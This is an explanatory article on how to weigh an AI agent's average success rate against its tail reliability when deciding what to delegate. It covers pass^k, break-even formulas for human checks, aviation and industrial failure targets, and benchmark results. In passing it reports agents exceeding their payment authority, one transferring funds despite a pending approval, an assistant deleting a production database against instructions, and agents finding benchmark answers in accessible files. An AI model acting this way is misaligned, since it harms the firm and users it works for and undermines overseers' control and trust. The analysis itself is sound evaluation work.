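# Average capability and tail reliability when deciding what to delegate to AI

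## What is the difference between usually succeeding and rarely failing badly?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write. It can look up a record, change it, send a message or move money, and it can carry on for many steps without a person typing each instruction. Developers usually report an agent's performance as one number, the share of test tasks it completes. That number is a fair guide to how much useful work the agent can do but a poor guide to whether it should work unsupervised, because it counts every failure equally and doesn't show where the failures occur.

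A firm might let an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order, checks that the right manager has approved it and sends the money. The firm can ask how often the agent pays invoices correctly, whether it would pay one particular invoice correctly every time if it could process that invoice repeatedly, and how serious a mistake would be. A clerk might fix a wrong reference number the next morning, but after a different mistake the firm might spend a year trying to get its money back. The answer to any one of these questions can be good while the answers to the other two are bad.

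*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts per model at each task. One task called for paying two equipment suppliers an instalment each. In five of its eight attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 instead paid off the suppliers' whole remaining balances, $21,320 more than it had authority to pay. On another task, GPT-6.1 Sol made five payments that were $20.47 below the approved amount. An attempt with either error counts as one failure in the completion rate. On a third task, Gemini 4 Argon read that an approval was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when it had authority for only $43,650. In another attempt at the same task, it waited for the approval. Rupawalla advises that nobody should yet use agents unsupervised for financial workflows.

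### Four terms

The *average success rate* is the share of attempts at a kind of task that succeed, no matter how bad the failures are. An agent that pays 900 of 1,000 invoices correctly has an average success rate of 90%.

*Tail reliability* is how well a system avoids bad failures, considering both how often they happen and how much damage the worst ones do. In statistics, a tail is the thin end of a distribution. If the firm ranked the agent's payments from harmless to most costly, the tail would be the few at the costly end.

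A *severe failure* is one that does harm far greater than the value of the task, or that nobody can undo. Suppose the agent saves the firm $5 of a clerk's time on each invoice. A single $50,000 payment to the wrong account then cancels the saving on 10,000 invoices. Severe failures need not involve money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

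*Unsupervised delegation* means giving an AI a task and letting its output or action take effect without a person checking it. The same agent can be acceptable when someone checks its work and unacceptable when no one does. If it only prepares the payments and an accountant releases them, a mistake costs money only if the accountant misses it. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay for general readers, write that tools that assist a person get a reliability "discount" for this reason, but that reliability is non-negotiable for unattended work.

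Researchers use "reliability" by itself more loosely. Some mean only that an agent gets the same task right every time. Rabanser and colleagues divide it into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (holding up when conditions or wording change), predictability (knowing when it is likely to fail) and safety (limits on how much harm a failure does). Tail reliability is closest to what they call safety, which they leave out of their overall reliability score because violations are "inherently a tail phenomenon". An average could make an agent look good even if it behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm the other 1%.

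### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Language models pick their words partly at random, and an agent that solves a task on Monday can fail at the identical task on Tuesday. Evaluators therefore run each task several times, and they have two common ways to summarise the results. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has probability p of succeeding at a given task, and its attempts are independent of each other, then for that task

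pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over all its tasks. When k is 1, both are simply the average success rate.

The measure pass@k comes from research on code generation. *PythonSaga* (2024) attributes it to Kulal and colleagues in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) supplied an unbiased way to estimate it. It suits programming because a programmer can generate several programs, run automatic tests on them and keep one that passes. In customer service, each customer gets only one conversation, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) brought pass^k into agent evaluation. The benchmark simulates customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 on them was below 25%. The models tested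 are now old, but the measure is still in use.

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With three successes in four attempts and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain no failure, so the estimate is 50%. Squaring the observed 75% success rate would give 56%, and over many tasks this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

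### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A always fails on the same 10% of the firm's invoices, say those in a foreign currency, and always succeeds on the rest. Agent B fails at random on 10% of attempts, whatever the invoice. If the firm tests each agent once on each of a few hundred invoices, both will have an average success rate of about 90%, and the firm won't be able to tell which agent is which. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises the many works that report only this single-attempt success rate, often from a single run.

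The two agents score differently when each attempts every invoice eight times. A always succeeds on nine-tenths of the invoices and always fails on the rest, which are in foreign currencies, so its average pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, is 90%. B has a 0.9 chance of success on every invoice, so its pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. B does better on pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds. It scores almost 100%, while A still scores 90% because repeated attempts don't help it with foreign-currency invoices.

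A and B are the two extremes. If attempts are independent, an agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%, depending on how tightly its failures cluster on particular tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency as the ratio of pass^k to the average success rate. Over eight attempts, that ratio is 1 for A and 0.48 for B. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compares pass^k with pass@k and treats a wide gap as a sign that the agent can do the task, but not reliably. The gap is zero for A and 57 percentage points for B.

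The firm, however, pays most invoices only once. Over eight *different* invoices drawn at random, A and B have the same 43% chance of making no mistakes, because each invoice has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong with either of them. They differ when the same invoice comes back. A will either always pay a monthly rent bill correctly or never do so, whereas B will get it wrong about once in ten months.

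The firm can also respond differently to each system's failures. Once it has found out that A cannot handle foreign currency, it can send those invoices to a clerk and let A pay the others. It can't do this with B, whose failures are not confined to one kind of invoice. *Bank-World* reports a failure very like A's in a task that involved dividing $40,000 among the partners in a business. In all eight attempts, Gemini 4 Argon paid out exactly $40,000 but made the same wrong split, which is consistent with leaving out $275 owed to the business. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol split the money correctly every time. A ninth attempt by Gemini would probably have failed too, but an accountant who knew about the omission could write a test to catch it.

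The firm can avoid A's failures only if it has found all the difficult kinds of invoice and can recognise each one before A pays it. A's average also depends on which invoices the firm gives it. If the firm starts buying more from abroad and foreign-currency invoices rise to 30% of the total, A's success rate drops to 70% even though A hasn't changed, while B's stays at 90%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) illustrates the general point with an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three-quarters of the work, the agent's average is 35%, which doesn't describe its performance on either task well.

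Retrying, on the other hand, helps with B but not A. A second attempt after each failure would cut B's failure rate from 10% to 1%, and a third would cut it to 0.1%. But this assumes that failed attempts are detectable and harmless. Programming often meets both conditions, since tests can reject a bad program before anyone uses it. Payments are harder to retry, because the money may be gone before the firm notices the mistake. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), which covers industrial equipment maintenance, uses pass^k on the grounds that retries are impractical there.

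Real agents can differ much as A and B do. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran a range of models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and Kimi-K3, a model with openly available weights, averaged 57.4%. Astra passed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and 147 on none, with mixed results on the other 129. Kimi-K3 passed 68 tasks every time and 31 never, with mixed results on the other 408. Astra's pass^20 score was 46.9% and Kimi-K3's was 17.6%. (Li and colleagues used the shortcut estimate, which runs somewhat high, because the unbiased one drops to zero for any task with fewer than k successes.) A firm that can check results dependably and retry at little cost would get more tasks done with Kimi-K3, which solved 93.9% of them at least once, against Astra's 71.0%.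 For work that takes effect immediately, Astra looks like the better choice, provided the firm knows which tasks not to give it.

### A third agent, with the same average and a costly tail

Neither pass@k nor pass^k measures what a failure costs. Agent C fails at random on 10% of attempts, as often as B. Suppose every failure by A or B is a wrong reference number, which a clerk corrects for $5. Of C's failures, 99 in 100 are also wrong reference numbers, but 1 in 100 sends $50,000 to the wrong account, and the firm never recovers it.

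| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% | 43% |
| Expected cost of failures per 1,000 invoices | $500 | $500 | $50,495 |

C costs about a hundred times as much as B, but no score built from passes and failures can reflect that difference, because the grader has already reduced each attempt to a yes or a no. More attempts and better statistics would not recover the lost information. Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that their own framework supports an evaluation of failure severity but cannot replace one.

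High consistency doesn't protect against bad failures either. An agent that pays a supplier every month into a bank account the supplier has closed is perfectly consistent. In the outcome-consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, a task with success rate p scores (2p − 1)², so a task that an agent always fails scores 1, the same as a task it always passes. They designed the measure this way to keep consistency separate from accuracy, so the score doesn't show whether the repeated result is good.

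Rabanser and colleagues' safety measure multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, and subtracts the product from 1. Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks and an agent that commits a high-severity one in 1% of tasks both score 0.99. In the invoice example, a severe failure costs as much as 10,000 trivial ones, so this scale would hide most of the difference between C and B. Rabanser and colleagues treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint, which guards against some of this, but a firm would still do better to replace the three levels with its own costs.

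Even with the right costs, C can be hard to recognise. It fails severely on one invoice in 1,000 on average, so about 37% of firms that ran it on 1,000 invoices would see no severe failure. Their records would show a small mistake on one invoice in ten, and nothing to distinguish C from B.

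## How rare must failures be before work can go unchecked?

A firm can stop checking an agent's work once the checks cost more than they save. To find that point, let p be the agent's failure rate, v the cost of one check and d the share of failures that a check catches. A failure that slips through costs L, and one that the checker catches costs r to repair. The firm's average cost per task is then

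without a check: pL

with a check: v + p(dr + (1 − d)L)

If L is greater than r, skipping the check is cheaper when

p < v / (d(L − r))

Suppose the firm's agent also orders supplies. A buyer spends $20 worth of time checking each order, catches 80% of the mistakes and spends $50 fixing each one caught. A wrong stationery order that goes out costs the firm $200, so the threshold for checking is an error rate of 20 / (0.8 × 150), or one in six. A wrong machine part stops a production line and costs $50,000, so the threshold is about one in 2,000. An agent that gets 99% of orders right can therefore order stationery unchecked, but its orders for machine parts should be checked because its error rate is 20 times the threshold.

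The formula compares only checked and unchecked work by the agent. The firm could also have the buyer place the order by hand, which takes $60 worth of time. For an agent that fails 1% of the time and costs almost nothing to run, the average costs per order are:

| | Stationery | Machine parts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, unchecked | $2.00 | $500.00 |
| Agent, checked | $20.80 | $120.40 |
| Buyer, by hand | $60, plus the buyer's own mistakes | $60, plus the buyer's own mistakes |

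The firm should let the agent order stationery unchecked. For machine parts, checking the agent's orders cuts the cost by three-quarters, but the remaining cost is still twice the buyer's $60, mainly because the checker misses one mistake in five. The checked agent is cheaper only if the buyer, working by hand, would get more than about one order in 830 wrong.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a version of this rule for factories in 1986 (Baudin, 2017). He said a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. The formula above reduces to Deming's when inspection catches every defect and repairs are free.

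Real checks are less perfect, which loosens the threshold. If the buyer caught only 20% of mistakes, the threshold for machine parts would go from one in 2,000 to one in 500. The agent would be no safer, but the check would be worth less, so the firm should look for a better check before it gives up checking. It should also count a catch only when someone fixes the mistake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviewing food-assistance payments in the United States, assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged. That makes d 64%, the share of detectable errors that are both flagged and corrected.

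Checkers also introduce mistakes. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI tools on financial documents and found that two models had lost marks for correct answers because one of the study's own answer keys was wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accounts for such mistakes by assuming that reviewed work has a fixed chance of being wrong, regardless of its quality before review. A check is then worthwhile only if the AI's failure rate exceeds that chance plus v/L. If 0.2% of machine-part orders were wrong even after review, the threshold would be 0.24%, nearly five times as high as one in 2,000. If an agent's work is wrong less often than reviewed work, it is better left unchecked, however much a failure costs.

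A firm will seldom know p exactly, and overestimating the agent's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to check each draft. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if it escapes, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to 0.85%. When the error rate is well above that, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time later spent on escaped errors. Believing it is ten times less reliable than it is wastes about seven minutes.

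### How a few failures make up most of the loss

The break-even formula assigns the same cost to every failure at a given kind of task, but agent C's failures differed in cost. Suppose that 4% of an agent's runs lose $50 each and 0.1% lose $100,000. The small failures cost $2 per run on average and the severe ones cost $100, so the severe ones make up 98% of the expected loss. Eliminating every small failure would raise the agent's success rate from 95.9% to 99.9% and reduce the expected loss by 2%. Halving the severe failures would raise the success rate by only 0.05 percentage points but cut the expected loss by 49%.

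The value of a check depends on the same few severe failures. Catching a $50 failure saves nothing when the repair also costs $50. A $20 check saves about $80 on average if the checker catches 80% of the severe failures, but only $15, less than it costs, if they catch 15%. A checker who is quick to spot small slips could catch 80% of all failures and still miss most of the severe ones, so the firm needs to know d separately for severe failures.

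It also needs a figure for L, and an average can mislead there too. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses American research on malpractice to estimate the "price of error" for a medical diagnosis. It assumes a lawsuit costs $500,000, and its other assumptions imply that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit. The average is therefore $333 per error, although in this calculation almost all errors cost nothing and a very few cost $500,000.

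The $333 also covers only the cost of lawsuits, so it leaves out harm to patients who never sue. With $333 as L and the buyer's figures for v, d and r, a diagnostic system that is wrong one time in twelve could work unchecked under the break-even formula, which few patients would accept. The firm or hospital doing the calculation has to decide whose losses to include.

How serious a mistake is also depends on how the result will be used. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sorts errors into five classes, from cosmetic to legally critical. It puts a wrong date in the middle class if the date only feeds a search index, but in the legally critical class if it determines a filing deadline. An agent that misreads dates at the same rate everywhere may therefore be fit to work unchecked in some offices but not others.

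### Losses too large to average

Expected loss counts one loss of $50,000 the same as a thousand losses of $50. That is reasonable for a firm that can absorb either, but not for one that a single loss could put out of business.

Suppose each task the agent does saves $50 but has a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 million. The expected loss is $20, so each task appears to leave the firm $30 better off. But the firm has only $1 million in reserve and pays out its profits each year. If it runs 10,000 of these tasks annually, it has a 9.5% chance of going bankrupt in the first year and a 39% chance within five. Once bankrupt, it can't earn the money back on later tasks. Its creditors would also bear part of the $2 million, so counting only the firm's own losses would understate the damage.

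Other losses can't be reversed with any amount of money, such as a death or the deletion of the only copy of a hospital's records. The firm needs to limit how often these may happen, however much the agent saves on other tasks. It can decide what chance of such a loss it will accept in a year and divide that by the number of tasks the agent does. If it accepts a chance of one in 1,000 and the agent does 10,000 tasks, the agent may cause such a loss on no more than one task in ten million. That is a hundred times stricter than the rate that appeared profitable. This limit also gets stricter as the agent does more tasks, whereas the break-even threshold stays the same.

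*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* argues for ceilings of this kind on the ground that no weighted average can stand in for them. The proof needs only two systems. Suppose the score gives 10% of its weight to reading amounts of money, and system A reads every amount wrongly but everything else perfectly. A scores 90%. System B is 85% accurate at everything, amounts included, and scores lower. The paper's remedy is to set a maximum error rate for each critical kind of error and reject any system that exceeds one of them. Average scores can then rank the systems that remain. (Showing by tests that a system is below such a maximum is a harder matter.)

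### Targets in aviation and industry

Safety engineers have set ceilings like this for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States, advises manufacturers in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) on how often each kind of equipment failure may occur. The rates are approximate averages per flight hour.

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
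|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure when they certified Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that an aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, so they set the tolerable rate for all system failures together at one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 different ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

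Under the FAA guidance, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, so a manufacturer can't just argue that one critical part is extremely reliable. A calculated rate of one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency generally considers a calculation alone too uncertain to prove that a failure is this rare, and often expects engineering judgement and qualitative analysis as well.

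The main general standard for industrial equipment is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508. It concerns what IEC (2022) calls functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, and it covers software faults as well as hardware breakdowns. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* sets out the standard's four levels. At level 1, equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown system, may fail on between one in ten and one in 100 demands. At level 4, the range is one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. For equipment rated by the hour, level 4 means between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours.

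Rabanser and colleagues take these fields as a model for judging AI agents. An agent's failure rate is usually given per task, so it must first be converted to an hourly rate, which depends on how fast the agent works. An agent that places 100 orders an hour and makes a severe mistake on one order in a million will average one such mistake every 10,000 hours, or a little over a year of continuous running. That rate may be acceptable for an office task, but it is 100,000 times the aviation limit for failures that could kill several people.

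### Approving the output and automating the task

Much current work with AI doesn't need rates near these, because a person approves the output before it takes effect. An agent that got three stationery orders in ten wrong would cost the firm $60 an order if nobody checked its work, the same as having the buyer do the job. Checking each order lowers the cost to $44. A weak agent can be a useful assistant as long as checking is much cheaper than doing the work.

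The required success rate rises sharply when a person stops checking the work. METR, a research organisation, measures AI capabilities by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind this measure warned that a 50% time horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can delegate tasks of that length. He wrote that tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify need success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating.

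He gave no derivation for the 98%. If nobody can check the result, and a person would have done the task without mistakes, automation pays only when the expected loss is smaller than the saving. At a 2% failure rate, automation breaks even when a failure costs fifty times what it saves, or $3,000 for an order that saves $60. If a mistake costs $50,000, the agent would need to succeed 99.88% of the time. The 98% is therefore better read as a reminder that 50% is far too low than as a standard to aim for.

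METR's note also warns that halving the number of human interventions may not halve the human work. As agents improve, their remaining failures are likely to be more complicated, and each will take longer to fix. In the break-even formula, p would fall, but r would rise, and v probably would too.

Ahuja compared the two standards by running AI tools on six kinds of financial paperwork, in 72 configurations of model, task and instructions. In 57 configurations, the tool got one whole case right in a single run, which is about what a manager sees in a demonstration. Only 32 met a standard for production use, which required 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, reproducible answers, genuine citations, and confidence scores that helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

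For the rest of the work, the cost depends on how much a person still has to read. When the tools gave no confidence scores, Ahuja found that reviewers had to check all of the output to keep remaining errors within 1%. Asking the tools for sources and confidence scores reduced the share that needed checking to 49%, though errors stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 configurations. The 1% limit also applies to all errors equally, even though some are more serious than others. One of the six tasks was to screen the names in an investor's documents against a reference list, where a false match wastes staff time but a missed match is a regulatory incident.

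Approval also protects the firm only if the person approving checks the work. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen to be just beyond what the AI did well. Consultants with AI help finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, though Lijo points out that people with little at stake might also check less. In Lijo's own experiment, the reviewer was an AI model. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The result may not carry over to people, but it shows how a review step can remain in place while d falls towards zero.

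### Comparing the agent with a person

People fail too, which is a good reason not to demand perfection from an agent. A firm that allows its agent only one failure in 2,000 may employ a human buyer who fails more often. The firm should compare how many *extra* failures the agent lets through, and Lijo uses this comparison to calculate a break-even point. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks than a person working alone, it saves time overall as long as each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. A tool that is faster and lets through fewer errors of the same kind is better however long each error takes to deal with.

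Comparing failure rates is enough only if the errors are of the same kind. Suppose a firm's buyer gets 2% of orders wrong and each mistake costs $200, an average of $4 per order. An AI agent gets only 0.5% wrong, but one in ten of its mistakes costs $50,000 and the rest cost $200. Although the agent fails a quarter as often, its mistakes cost the firm an average of $25.90 per order, more than six times as much.

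Good figures on how often people make errors of a known severity are hard to find. For medical diagnosis, Singh and colleagues (2014) estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. Zellinger and Thomson cite this estimate and, because some people receive several diagnoses in a year, assume an error rate of about one in 100 per diagnosis. On that assumption, an AI that was wrong in 1% of diagnoses would make errors about as often as doctors do. We couldn't tell whether it was as safe without also knowing how many of the errors were serious and how many a second doctor or a later test corrected.

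Aviation provides a figure for severe failures, though a much rougher one. If system faults caused a tenth of the severe accidents in the regulators' estimate for Concorde, everything else, including pilots' mistakes, caused about nine in every ten million flight hours. Pilots make mistakes far more often than that, but co-pilots, air traffic controllers and warning systems catch most of them. An AI that replaced one of the people in this system would have to match the reliability of the whole system, which includes catching the errors that person used to catch in others.

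The FAA doesn't set a numerical target for pilots because it considers the probability of crew or maintenance errors infeasible to calculate at present. Manufacturers must show that the crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. Otherwise, they must change the task or the equipment. AI agents are hard to fit into this scheme because they are equipment doing a person's job, and an engineer can't assume that an agent will notice trouble as a trained pilot would.

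Offices also limit human error in less formal ways. A buyer places perhaps twenty orders a day, so a colleague may notice a misunderstanding before it has affected many of them. An agent could repeat it hundreds of times in an hour. Many firms also have spending limits and require a second signature, and it matters whether those controls still apply when the agent takes over. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, when the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did when ordinary human review continued on the unflagged cases.

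Containment can make an agent acceptable without making it more accurate. By the break-even formula, if an agent fails 1% of the time, leaving its work unchecked is cheaper than having the buyer check it as long as a mistake costs less than $2,550. If the firm can cap the damage from any one order below that amount, it can let the agent place orders alone.

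## How reliable are today's AI agents?

The most accurate of the 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* completes 80% of its test tasks. When it repeats the same tasks several times, it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others for about one task in five. A 20% failure rate would be too high to leave even the stationery orders unchecked, since checking them is worthwhile once more than one in six goes wrong. The test tasks are harder than ordering stationery, but so are many jobs that firms want to delegate.

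The tracker shows the latest results of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline tasks from τ-bench. The 165 GAIA questions require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In the airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Another team had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

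Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its word choice, but results still varied because of small differences in how busy servers do arithmetic. They also ran the tasks under worse conditions. An AI model reworded each instruction as a hurried user might type it, with slips and abbreviations. Simulated faults, such as time-outs, affected a fifth of the agent's calls to its tools. In other runs the data changed format, so that a departure time of 14:00 became 2:00 PM. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for broken rules and graded how serious each violation was.

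The consistency score measures whether repeated attempts have similar outcomes, follow similar steps, and use similar amounts of time and money. Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change. Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its results. The overall reliability score averages these three and leaves out safety. Princeton University lists a higher safety score than overall score for all 15 agents, so including safety in the average would have raised every agent's overall score, even that of an agent that broke a rule in a third of its tasks.

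### What has improved and what hasn't

Accuracy on the leaderboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These figures replace those in the first version of the paper to correct two problems. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five attempts had the same result, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04. Agents could also find the answers to some GAIA questions in a file they had access to or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers have since blocked these routes.

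Agents have clearly improved in calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate, and in obedience to rules. Rabanser and colleagues found that older models tended to be overconfident and that the stated confidence of recent ones, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, is closer to their true success rates. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and the most accurate agent on the leaderboard broke them in only about 1% of tasks. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation.

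It's less clear that the remaining violations have become milder. Rabanser and colleagues describe most of them as low to moderate in severity. But on Princeton University's leaderboard, nine of the 15 agents have a severity score below 0.5, which means their violations were on average worse than medium. Seven of those nine rarely broke rules, doing so in fewer than a tenth of their tasks.

Most agents also cope well with technical faults and changes of format, but rewording is harder for them. The agent with the highest overall score keeps only 84% of its accuracy when the instructions are rephrased without changing their meaning. A firm that tests an agent with the firm's own tidy instructions could therefore overestimate how well the agent will do with real customers.

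Consistency has improved little. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. With five attempts per task, a score of 0.87 means that 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results, and a score of 0.55 means that 47% to 70% did. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task. Newer models are still inconsistent too. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on a quarter of the business tasks that Li and colleagues set it.

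For a firm deciding what to delegate, the top scores are more encouraging than the word "inconsistent" suggests. If an 80%-accurate agent failed at random, like agent B in the invoice example, its outcome consistency over five attempts would average about 0.5. The leaderboard's most accurate agent scores 0.85. Most of its failures must therefore be on tasks it fails nearly every time, like agent A's foreign-currency invoices, and a firm may be able to identify those tasks and not delegate them.

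An agent's confidence ratings are of limited help in finding its failures. Discrimination measures whether an agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores on the leaderboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent is among those at 0.54. Its confidence ratings scored 0.81 for predictability, but would have scored 0.84 if it had given 80% confidence on every task.

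On GAIA, discrimination hasn't noticeably improved, and it has worsened in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues report that it has generally improved on τ-bench, but their charts show that for most models, setting aside low-confidence attempts raised accuracy no more than setting aside random ones would have. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A model can therefore be right about its overall success rate and still give a firm little idea of which invoices to check.

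These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step). A different scaffold could produce a different pattern of failures. An AI model assigned the severity grades, and it makes mistakes. Turning off the models' randomness may have made them look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

The study's biggest limitation for judging tail reliability is its small number of attempts. Under normal conditions, each agent attempted 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 attempts. If an agent made a severe mistake once in 1,000 attempts on average, there would be an 88% chance of seeing none in 130. The study is therefore much better evidence about common failures than about rare, severe ones.

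### Benchmarks that grade the damage

In a few other evaluations, people grade how bad an AI's failures are. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) had professionals from 44 occupations set tasks from their own work and compare the AI's output with a human expert's, without being told which was which. OpenAI's GPT-5 won 39% of these comparisons. Other experts then looked at the work that had lost.

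About 3% of the new graders' ratings were "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if used. Examples include a wrong diagnosis and a recommendation to commit fraud. About another 26% were "bad", meaning the work was unfit for use but not dangerous. Roughly half rated the work usable but weaker than the human version. In the remaining 23%, the new graders preferred GPT-5's work, contrary to the original verdict, which shows how much expert judgements vary.

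Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, at most about 1.8% of all its work was catastrophic by these ratings. An expert's work on one of these tasks costs $361 on average and GPT-5's costs less than a dollar, so using GPT-5 unchecked saves about $360 a task. At a rate of 1.8%, an average loss of $20,000 per catastrophic mistake would cancel this saving even if GPT-5's other failures cost nothing, assuming the experts never made such mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out catastrophic mistakes. They also graded the severity only of GPT-5's failures, so there is no human rate for comparison. GPT-5 is also now more than a year old.

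*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed benchmark, in medicine. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 versions with irrelevant details changed. Doctors rated how much harm would result from wrongly taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An action counted as severe only if all three of its raters agreed.

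In results from 2026, AI medical advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Tools built for clinicians, which look up medical sources before answering, did best. Every system was better than no advice, since doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, but even the lowest rate is about one case in 34.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the AI left out something the patient needed. Reviewers may find these particularly hard to catch because they have to think of what is missing instead of judging what is written. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

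Their figures probably overstate how often patients would come to harm. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted if the AI had implied it without stating it. A doctor reading the advice might also supply what was missing. But doctors don't always improve on an AI's advice. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave 101 doctors cases to manage with and without AI help. Those with access to AI did better, but they often left out its good suggestions and still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

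A model's severe errors may not recur across runs, so running it several times can help expose them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether 21 models would repeat harmful next steps that a doctor had suggested. Keeping only the steps that recurred in most of a model's runs left fewer harmful ones. For ten of the models, it removed every step graded as potentially fatal. For the other 11, some of those steps appeared in most runs, so running the model again would not have exposed them.

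### Failures inside finished work

Benchmarks can only count the failures their graders look for. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) instead uses complaints from people who use agents. The researchers gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They used an AI classifier to find posts describing an agent that had handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, leaving out cases where the agent wasn't capable enough. The classifier found 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 types.

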